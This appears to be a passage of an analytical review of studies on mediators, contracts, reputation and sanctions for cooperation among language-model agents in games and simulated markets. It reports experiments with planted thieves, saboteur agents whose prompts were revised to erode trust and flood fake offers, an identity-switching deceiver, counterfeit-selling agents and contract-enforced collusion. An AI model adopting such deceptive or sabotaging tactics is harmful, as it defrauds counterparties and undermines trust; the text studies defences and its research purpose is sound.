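None of these agents had a toxic persona. A toxic agent could ignore the mediator's suggestion, because a suggestion doesn't change the payoffs. For this reason, Tewolde and colleagues list third-party recommendations and cheap talk as devices that can't resolve a social dilemma.

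### A mediator that acts for the agents

*Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) analyses a more powerful kind of mediator. Each player can either make its own move or delegate it to the mediator, which chooses that move based on which players have delegated.

Consider again the two operators that promised to hold back heavy downloads at the evening peak. They could let the network's owner control their downloads under a published rule. If both delegate, the owner holds back both operators' downloads. If only one delegates, the owner lets that operator download freely, which counts as defecting. With the same payoffs as before, the game becomes:

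| | Second operator cooperates | Second operator defects | Second operator delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operator cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| First operator defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| First operator delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second operator delegates, the first gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If the second makes its own move, the first gets the same by delegating as by defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and neither operator has to trust the other. Delegating also partly protects an operator against a hostile one that defects, because it gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get by cooperating on its own.

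This protection depends on what the mediator does when only one operator delegates. If it cooperated on that operator's behalf, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and the other operator could score 3 points by defecting. One of the mediators in Tewolde and colleagues' published sample prompts has this flaw.

Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in any symmetric game, where the players' positions are interchangeable, a mediator can follow a rule that achieves the highest total payoff and gives no player a reason to stop delegating to it. The players need to tell the mediator only whether they delegate. But negotiators often aren't interchangeable (one operator may want 20 Mbps and the other 100), and the proof doesn't cover those cases.

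Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator by trial and error instead of writing its rule by hand. The agents, which were simple neural networks rather than language models, learned alongside it in variants of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. When the mediator learned only to maximise total welfare, agents sometimes refused to delegate because its goal conflicted with theirs or because they could exploit agents that had delegated. The researchers solved this by also training the mediator to make delegation worthwhile for each agent.

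Ivanov and colleagues also varied how long agents were committed after delegating, and found that longer commitments gave the mediator more power. An operator that delegates for the whole evening can't take back control just as the network gets busy.

### A payment for breaking the agreement

A contract changes the payoffs directly. The agents agree on payments between them that depend on what each one does. Suppose the two operators sign a contract under which whoever defects pays the other 2 points:

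| | Second operator cooperates | Second operator defects |
|---|---|---|
| First operator cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| First operator defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both defect, the payments cancel out. Each operator now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 point would make a selfish operator cooperate, because defecting gains it only 1. The larger payment also compensates the victim in full, so an operator that cooperates with a defector still gets 2, while one that delegates to the mediator would get only 1 against a defector.

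The protection applies only if both operators sign and someone can collect the payment. An agent whose principal has no money could sign any contract without risking a payment. Tewolde and colleagues also note that payments can't compensate for some losses, such as the loss of an item to which its owner is emotionally attached.

Contracts can also enforce agreements between wrongdoers. In the simulated Cournot market, each colluding firm could earn an extra $200 per round by entering its rival's market. If the firms could sign a contract that cost any firm doing so $300, neither would enter, and customers would lose the competition that protected them. Tewolde and colleagues warn that better tools for cooperation could also help agents collude.

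### Six models and four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested mediators and contracts, along with repetition and reputation, on language models in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. The cheaper seller gains 2 points at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut the other until both charge 2.

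The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each agent was told to maximise its own points. For mediation and contracts, every agent first proposed a rule or a contract, then voted for all the proposals it approved of. The agents then decided whether to use the proposal with the most votes. The researchers ran every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

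In the table, a score of 0 means the agents earned what they would have if everyone had defected, and a score of 1 means they earned what they would have if everyone had cooperated. The last column follows from the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Each cooperative choice lowers the payoff of the player who makes it by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2, so the average payoff is 1 plus the share of cooperative choices.

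| Mechanism | Average score in four games | Score after selection | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Reputation, with records of past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated | 36% |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not calculated | 41% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 | 77% |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 83% |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 84% |

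Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated in about half of its choices outside the public goods game.

Contracts and mediation worked best, but the gap between them is only slightly larger than the paper's margins of error. Much of the gap comes from the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen, which often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best move, then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

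Contracts had a high average, but the results were uneven. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point that each player gets when nobody contributes. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each gets when everyone contributes. These averages varied a lot between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues do describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, at least while the group included models that occasionally defected.

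The "selection" column shows what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. The calculation starts with a population divided equally among the six models and runs for 1,000 steps, in which the more successful models gain share. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o died out and cooperation, already low, nearly disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured models that cooperated, and the final populations earned almost the maximum.

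This calculation assumes that users want high payoffs. A firm that runs a saboteur to hurt a rival may keep using it even if its payoffs are low. The agents in these games were selfish, but none was malicious, so the scores don't show how the mechanisms would perform against an agent that tries to make them fail. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde's article about the project, describes tests against deceptive and exploitative adversaries as ongoing work.

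### Why cooperation fell when partners changed

Agents cooperated in 77% of their choices when they kept the same partner, but in only 41% when they met a new partner every round and could see how that partner had behaved recently. Cooperation was slightly lower, at 36%, when they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners, which should have helped them recognise justified refusals to cooperate.

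The agents also didn't reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Tewolde suggests that a contract is easier to understand than a partner's history, because the contract states how the payoffs have changed, while an agent has to work out what the history implies.

Reputation appears to do worse here than in Ren and colleagues' test of RepuNet, which found 93% cooperation. But half of RepuNet's agents had an altruistic persona, and its agents could drop partners they distrusted, while agents in the newer test had to play whomever they met. Tewolde cautions that the comparison of mechanisms covers only one or two versions of each, so a better reputation system might rank higher.

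### Who writes the mediator's rule

Letting the agents propose the rule worked fairly well in these games. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators would have made it stable for everyone to delegate, and the rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Usually one good proposal was enough, because all the agents recognised and approved it.

A saboteur could propose a bad rule and vote against every good one. With only two agents, this might produce a tie, and the program would then pick one of the proposals at random. But an honest agent doesn't have to delegate to a bad mediator or sign a bad contract, so the saboteur could prevent cooperation but couldn't use the vote to force an exploitative rule on the other agent.

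The company that runs a commercial marketplace would probably write the mediator's rule. For Maestro's optimiser, the researchers chose formulas that balanced the agents' interests. A network owner that earned more from high throughput could choose different ones, and the operators might never learn why the mediator recommended 70 Mbps instead of 50. If the rule is public, the operators can at least calculate what the mediator would recommend before they delegate.

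The rule can also guarantee that nobody loses by delegating. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a mediator to which each agent submits the move it would make alone and its choice of whether to delegate. The mediator then looks for moves that increase the delegating agents' total payoff without leaving any of them worse off. If both operators delegate and submit "defect", which would give each a payoff of 1, the mediator makes both cooperate instead and each gets 2. Other mediators may use delegating agents to punish those that don't delegate, which can reduce the punishing agents' own payoffs, but this mediator never does so.

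Agents also have to trust the mediator to follow its rule. This is easier when the rule is a short table, as in the games of Tewolde and colleagues, where the mediator only counts how many agents have delegated. A language-model mediator with more discretion could make mistakes or fall for a toxic agent's manipulation.

Most negotiations need a mediator with some discretion, because the mediator can't see the worst terms each party would accept and has to judge whether the parties' claims are exaggerated.

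### What a contract can't describe

A contract can attach payments only to conduct that somebody can observe and describe. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms whose agents build software together. A contract can require each agent to contribute, but it may be impossible to tell whether an agent worked hard or did the minimum. Both agents may then contribute as little as the contract allows.

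Economists call such contracts incomplete. Huang and colleagues model a contract as a rule that can't tell certain situations apart, and so has to treat them alike even when the best action differs between them. They then define the cooperation gap under a mechanism M as

Δ(M) = E[W*(s) − W(M, s)]

where W*(s) is the highest total payoff possible in situation s, W(M, s) is the highest total that self-interested agents can reach in equilibrium under M, and E is the average over all situations. Their theorem states that this gap is greater than zero for every mechanism that meets a certain condition.

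The argument depends mostly on that condition, which requires that in some situations that can occur, no equilibrium under the mechanism achieves the best total. The gap is then positive in those situations and never negative in the others, so its average is positive. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't apply where a contract can cover everything relevant, or where unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. The conference version of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* states that "no common mechanism" can remove the loss, a more cautious claim than the earlier "no realistic mechanism".

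In one experiment, pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent also chose between high and low effort, a choice the contract couldn't detect. Some pairs had no contract, some negotiated an agreement in ordinary language that nobody enforced, and some negotiated one that a coding agent turned into a program and the system enforced. The table gives a welfare score averaged over five models, where 100 is the best joint outcome.

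| Agents' instructions | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| Neither instruction | 9 | 89 | 87 |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.5 | 100 | 99.9 |

An enforced contract got selfish agents to choose cooperation 82% of the time, but they often put in little effort, which the contract couldn't detect. As a result, their welfare score was only 39, about 60 points below that of agents that cared about the group. When effort wasn't part of the game, the difference was 16 points and could be due to chance.

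The paper gives too little attention to the middle row, where agents that had no instruction to be selfish reached 89 with an agreement that nobody enforced. Enforcement added nothing. These models mostly kept to the agreement, although in theory an unenforced agreement should have no effect, and the gap that the contract left was about 13 points instead of 60. Much of the problem therefore came from telling the agents to care only about themselves.

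Enforcement can also lock agents into a bad agreement. In a second experiment, agents fished from a shared pond and could agree on catch limits. When the fish stock grew at a known rate, enforced contracts reduced the total catch compared with no contract, while unenforced agreements increased it. The agents often set the limits far too low, and they renegotiated an inefficient contract in only 12% of the rounds when they could have improved it. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the enforced limit in 28% of rounds.

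Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should build agents that care about others' payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other 2, so it will cooperate without any contract if it gives the other's score more than half the weight of its own. But a marketplace can't set how much weight other firms' agents give to others' scores. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that one selfish agent can exploit a group of generous ones and make cooperation collapse, so agents would need a way to check each other's motives before relying on them.

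### An agent that prefers harm to a good deal

Mediators and contracts work on greedy agents because a greedy agent wants the higher payoff that cooperation brings, but a malicious agent may not. Suppose it gives the other side's payoff a negative weight, as Abdelnabi and colleagues did for a named victim, so that it values an outcome at its own payoff minus w times the other side's. If it delegates to the mediator or signs the contract, both sides get 2, which it values at 2 − 2w. If it refuses and both defect, each gets 1, which it values at 1 − w. It therefore refuses whenever w is greater than 1, meaning that it cares more about the other side's loss than about its own gain.

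The mechanism still helps the honest agent, which gets 1 point by delegating instead of the 0 it would get by cooperating with a defector. But neither a voluntary mediator nor a voluntary contract can give it the 2 points it would get from an honest partner. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* tests defences in a market where some traders are hostile.

A marketplace could instead make signing a condition of entry. The size of the payment then matters more for a malicious agent than for a selfish one. Suppose w is 1 and the contract charges a defector 1.2 points. A malicious agent that defects against an honest one gets 1.8 and leaves its victim with 1.2, an outcome it values at 0.6. It values mutual cooperation at 0, so it defects. If the payment is 2, defecting gives it 1 and leaves the victim with 2, an outcome it values at −1. The larger payment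 covers all the harm to the victim, so defecting hurts only the malicious agent, however much it wants to hurt the other side.

This works only if the contract describes the harmful act, and a saboteur that rejects every offer hasn't broken any promise.

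## A test of eight mechanisms in a market with hostile traders

Sanctions, reputation, mediators and contracts are hard to rank because most tests of them use different games. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (July 2026) tested eight mechanisms in the same simulated market and added traders that always steal.

The market has 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 and three goods, A, B and C, each produced by six agents. Agents gain nothing by consuming the good they make, so they have to swap it for the other two. There is no money. Each agent can trade and exchange private messages with seven to nine neighbours, and can post messages that everyone reads. The prompt tells every agent to maximise its own utility and that it owes the others no loyalty. Ng and Shen call these agents honest to distinguish them from the planted thieves, although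 nothing stops them from stealing too.

### One trade and the gain from stealing

A trader loses 1 point for each unit it produces and gains 3 points for each unit it consumes of a good it needs. If an A producer and a B producer swap one unit each, each gains 2 points overall.

An agent that receives an offer can also take the goods and deliver nothing. If the B producer does this, it gains 3 points from the stolen unit and keeps its own unit of B, while the A producer is left 1 point down. The thief gains another 3 points if it can swap the unit it kept with another agent in the same round. After that, a single leftover unit vanishes, because goods spoil by 20% between rounds and the program rounds down. A thief that plans ahead can instead skip production and save 1 point. Stealing can therefore earn up to 3 points more than an honest swap.

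A thief also loses the partner it steals from. Each agent's prompt lists how often every past partner has delivered or stolen, so a thief with eight neighbours soon has no one left to steal from.

The first 50 rounds have no planted thieves. Four join in round 51, four more in round 101 and another eight in round 151, bringing them to 16 of the 34 traders. These thieves follow fixed code and steal at every opportunity.

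### Eight sets of rules

| Version | Rule |
|---|---|
| Communication only | Agents rely on messages and their memory of past partners |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score for each agent, based on its trades |
| Link-cutting | Agents also see scores, and can drop neighbours and request new ones |
| Mediation | If both sides delegate a trade to a mediator, neither can steal |
| Contracts | Two agents sign delivery terms, and whoever breaks them pays the other 6 points |
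| Governance ladder | A program issues a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, then a three-round suspension |
| Complaints | A victim pays 1 point to file. A guilty trader loses 5 and the victim receives 3. A failed complaint costs another 2 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent can anonymously spend 1 point to take 3 from any other agent |

The governance ladder is adapted from the one in the Cournot market but flags different conduct. It flags agents that steal in more than 40% of their recent trades, rob the same partner three times in five rounds, produce less than half the usual amount for three rounds, or complete fewer than two trades in five rounds. The last rule could also flag an honest trader that nobody wants to deal with.

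The table below shows the average honest agent's utility, added up over each block of 50 rounds. Some totals differ by a point because of rounding.

| Version | No thieves | 4 thieves | 8 thieves | 16 thieves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Link-cutting | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance ladder | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |
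| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation finished 29% above communication alone. But the thieves did little harm even without a formal mechanism. Utility in the communication-only market fell by just 11% between the first block and the last. If each of the 16 thieves had eight neighbours and robbed each of them once, there would be 128 thefts in a market with 12,563 trades over the whole run.

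Under mediation, utility rose as thieves arrived. More thieves shouldn't make honest traders better off, so utility probably rose because the agents were finding reliable partners over time. Ng and Shen didn't include a 200-round run without thieves, which would have tested this.

Mediation divided the gains less evenly than the governance ladder. Its Gini coefficient was 0.221, while the ladder's was 0.068, the lowest of the eight mechanisms. If half the traders in each market earned one amount and the other half earned a higher amount, each trader in the poorer half would earn about 870 points under mediation and 1,110 under the ladder. A principal that can't predict which half its agent will be in might well prefer the ladder.

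### Why complaints and sanctions did worse than nothing

Suppose a complaint succeeds with probability p. A victim that wins receives 3 points after paying the fee of 1, for a net gain of 2. A victim that loses pays the fee and the fine, 3 points in all. On average, complaining is worth

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

so it pays only if the chance of success is above 60%. Even a certain win doesn't fully make up for the theft. The victim ends up with 1 point, when an honest swap would have given it 2.

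Ng and Shen's explanation is incomplete. They argue that the fee and the fine deterred victims, so thieves rarely faced a complaint. But the adjudicator checks complaints against a public record of trades, so a real victim should win nearly every time. And if nobody had filed, the market should have done about as well as the communication-only one. Instead, its agents earned 112 points less in the first 50 rounds, before any planted thief had arrived. Agents may have filed too many bad complaints, but explaining the gap this way would require about three failed complaints per agent every four rounds, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

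The costly sanctions raise the same problem. Ng and Shen blame second-order free riding, but if every agent had left punishment to the others, nobody would have lost anything and the total would have been close to 1,209. With costly sanctions, the market scored 129, 135, 137 and 123 points less in the four blocks than with communication alone. The gap existed without thieves and hardly changed as their number grew.

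A more likely cause is that the honest agents punished each other. Each point spent on punishment destroys 4 in total, so an average of 0.65 points spent per agent per round would explain the whole gap in the first block. The announcements of anonymous punishments may also have discouraged trade. Counting the sanctions and their targets would help decide between these explanations.

Complaints can work when they cost little to make. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market where GPT-4o sellers could pass off low-quality products as high-quality ones. Sellers earned $6 per sale from a false listing and $4 from an honest high-quality one. In one version, sellers could back a high-quality claim with an $8 deposit, which went to the buyer if the claim proved false. A challenge cost the buyer $1, with no further fine for losing, so a buyer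 could expect to gain from a challenge if they thought the chance of winning was more than one in eight.

With deposits, counterfeit sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0, and sellers and buyers both earned more. There were only five runs of each version, but the drop is about three standard errors. Nobody planted thieves or told the sellers to cheat. Deposits helped less when Lei and colleagues put sellers under pressure from a price war, with counterfeit sales averaging 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without.

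### Contracts that got in the way of trade

Contracts ranked first in the small games of Tewolde and colleagues, but in this market they ranked below communication alone, and the number of trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717.

Each of the small games needed only one contract, but in the market every deal needed its own. One agent had to propose the contract, and the other had to review and sign it before either delivered. Agents drew up 4,817 contracts. The other side rejected 723 and let 725 expire, so 30% never took effect. Of the 3,330 that fell due, 708 (21%) ended in a breach.

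Earlier results suggested that contracts can confuse weaker models. Tewolde and colleagues also tested a coordination game in which both players do best by making the same ambitious choice, and contracts were the only mechanism that failed to solve the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B.

An honest trader also has little reason to sign a contract with a reliable partner. The contract adds steps, and if the trader fails to deliver, it owes 6 points, three times what it stood to gain from a one-unit swap. A contract with a thief is worth signing, because the victim loses 1 point on the unit it hands over but collects 6.

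However, the damage was smaller than the drop in trade suggests. The contract market had 22% as many trades as the communication-only market but produced 93% as much utility, so its trades must have been larger or more useful. A simple swap creates 4 points for the two traders together, but honest agents in the communication-only market earned only about 1.7 points per trade between them, so many of those trades achieved little. Ng and Shen treat high trade volume as a sign of success, but mediation had the highest utility with 8,330 trades, a third fewer than communication alone.

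Contracts also worked better against thieves than their total score indicates. They scored 47 points less than communication alone in the first block, then 23 and 13 points less, and 4 points more when almost half the traders were thieves. One would expect this from a protection that lowers scores by the same amount however much theft there is, and so helps overall only when theft is common.

### A reputation score that trusts newcomers

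The reputation score may have done badly because it reacts slowly. Every agent starts at 1. After each trade, the new score is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 if the trade succeeded. A new thief therefore has a perfect score, which doesn't fall below 0.5 until its seventh theft. An agent that relied on this score instead of asking its neighbours would be easy to rob.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a more careful score for a marketplace that can't check sellers' claims and sees only buyers' complaints, which cost nothing to file. After each round, a seller's reputation recovers slightly and then falls by

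c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the rate of complaints, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The tolerance τ, about 7.5% in their simulation, protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. A seller with a 6% complaint rate loses nothing. With λ at 3.6, the same excess of complaints costs a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero. The reason is that buyers check trusted sellers less closely, so each complaint probably stands for more lies.

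This rule gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers of all the policies Yang and colleagues compared, on all four models tested, largely by reducing the sales of low-rated sellers who lied. The selling agents themselves became more honest when the program also reminded them, after their rating fell, to reconsider what might have caused the drop.

### Saboteurs that can talk

The thieves in the first phase couldn't lie or spread rumours. In the second phase, Ng and Shen attacked the mediation market with saboteurs that ran on the same model as the honest agents. They wrote the saboteurs' instructions six times, revising them after seeing how earlier versions failed.

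| Attack on mediation | Honest agents' total | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded thieves | 1,556 | – |
| Saboteurs, version 1 | 1,773 | +14.0% |
| Version 2 | 1,489 | −4.3% |
| Version 3 | 1,452 | −6.7% |
| Version 4 | 1,519 | −2.4% |
| Version 5 | 1,519 | −2.4% |
| Version 6 | 1,350 | −13.3% |

Generic lies had little effect because honest agents could check them against the record of trades. The sixth version cast doubt on traders' motives instead. An agent can't verify whether its partner is saving its best offers for somebody else. These saboteurs also flooded honest traders with offers they would never honour. In rounds 51–100, honest agents made 1,367 trades with each other, 28.5% fewer than the 1,912 they made when the thieves were hard-coded.

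The attack was limited even in the sixth version. The saboteurs still stole automatically, which exposed them, and the model controlled only their messages and their votes on the mediator's rule. The agents chose that rule before the first round, and the saboteurs arrived in round 51, so they could have voted on it only if there was a later vote. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when saboteurs help write the rules.

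The thieves also kept their names. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested a deceiver that changed identities. It ran up to nine of the 12 seller identities in a used-car market and replaced any identity whose reputation fell below 0.3 with a new one that started at 0.8. It took less than 5% of revenue with three identities and 10–17% with nine, depending on the buyers' model. With nine, buyers also made about six bids per step instead of ten, though part of the drop in bids was unavoidable because only three honest sellers remained.

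A hostile instruction also does more damage with some models than with others. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a marketplace for second-hand goods. With ordinary instructions, sellers went through with 15.4% of agreed sales even though they didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. When sellers were told to exploit other traders, that share averaged 33.4% across five models and reached 55.5% with GPT-5.4. A saboteur running on a different model might therefore have done more or less harm to Ng and Shen's market.

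### How much of this is luck?

Ng and Shen acknowledge that they ran each version only once. Their first saboteurs raised honest agents' utility by 14%, even though they were stealing. The paper suggests that the saboteurs acted as extra trading partners, but the rise may have been luck. If so, luck could also explain a 13.3% fall.

The seven mediation runs give a rough idea of how much luck matters. Their totals average 1,523, with a standard deviation of 129. If all seven attacks were equally harmful and the totals differed only by luck, the lowest would typically be 1.35 standard deviations below the average, or about 1,348. The sixth version's total was 1,350, so luck alone could explain it. The attack may still have worked, and the drop in trade between honest agents suggests it did, but that drop was measured in the same run.

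If the other versions of the market vary as much as mediation does, the difference between any two single runs has a standard error of about 182 points. The five versions in the middle of the ranking, from link-cutting to reputation, span only 247 points, so their order means little. Costly sanctions trail communication alone by almost three standard errors and complaints by about two. The second phase partly replicates mediation's lead. All seven of its runs beat the one run with communication only, by an average of 314 points, or 2.3 standard errors.

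Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison yet. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which simulates an online forum, calls reliance on single runs a critical limitation and uses 30 runs.

More runs would not remove every doubt, because small changes in wording can also affect the results. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of GPT-5.2 agents the same persona in two formats, with 30 runs for each. Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma was 98.2% with one format and 23.0% with the other. The largest shift for DeepSeek V3.2, a later relative of the model in the market, was only 7.7 points.

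Besides explaining the rules, the prompt for the mediation market told agents that delegation was their "strongest tool against defection" and advised them to use it with partners that had stolen before. Some of mediation's lead may come from this advice. A fairer comparison would give agents equally encouraging advice about every mechanism.

### The comparison that nobody ran

Ng and Shen call a mechanism robust if honest agents' utility stays positive under the strongest attack, relative to a market without the mechanism under the same attack. They conclude that mediation is robust by this definition. But they never exposed the communication-only market to the saboteurs, so they did not test the comparison that the definition requires.

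The closest available comparison is the 1,209 points that honest agents earned with communication alone against the hard-coded thieves. With mediation, they earned 141 points more under its worst attack, a difference of less than one standard error. The talking saboteurs might have hurt an unprotected market more, since its traders depend entirely on trust, or less, since Ng and Shen tuned the attack specifically against mediation.

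Positive utility is also an easy standard to meet. All eight markets met it against the hard-coded thieves, including the one with costly sanctions. Ng and Shen describe mediation as "bent but not broken", but that description would fit any of the eight.

### Is prevention better than punishment?

Ng and Shen also conclude that preventing theft works better than punishing it afterwards. When both sides delegate to the mediator, which happened in 57.8% of trades, the goods change hands simultaneously, so theft is impossible. Nobody has to identify a thief or collect a fine, and an agent loses nothing by delegating unless it was planning to steal.

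However, the first phase wasn't a fair test of punishment, because hard-coded thieves steal whatever the penalty. A first fine might have stopped a thief that took its own score into account, but fines can't deter these thieves, so the governance ladder can protect honest traders only by suspending the thieves. A thief that moves up one step every round is suspended after five rounds and then sits out three. If it then returns to the bottom of the ladder, it can still steal in five of every eight rounds.

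Mediation was also free, while complaints and sanctions cost points. If all the mediated trades were between the 18 honest agents, each used the mediator about 535 times. A fee of 0.65 points per use would then have wiped out mediation's lead over communication alone, assuming agents kept delegating as often. Even a small fee adds up because prevention has to cover every honest trade as well as the dishonest ones, whereas punishment costs nothing until an agent makes an accusation.

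The rest of the ranking doesn't clearly separate prevention from punishment either. Contracts were supposed to guarantee delivery, yet they ranked below the governance ladder, which only punishes. The deposits that Lei and colleagues tested also punish sellers after the fact, and they worked well. Buyers could claim them cheaply, and sellers had paid them in advance. The two lowest mechanisms in Ng and Shen's ranking both charge the agent that wants to act against a thief, and that charge may matter more than whether the mechanism acts before or after the theft.

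The mediator also had an easy job because it only had to carry out swaps that both sides had already agreed to. It never had to propose terms or persuade a party that preferred no deal.
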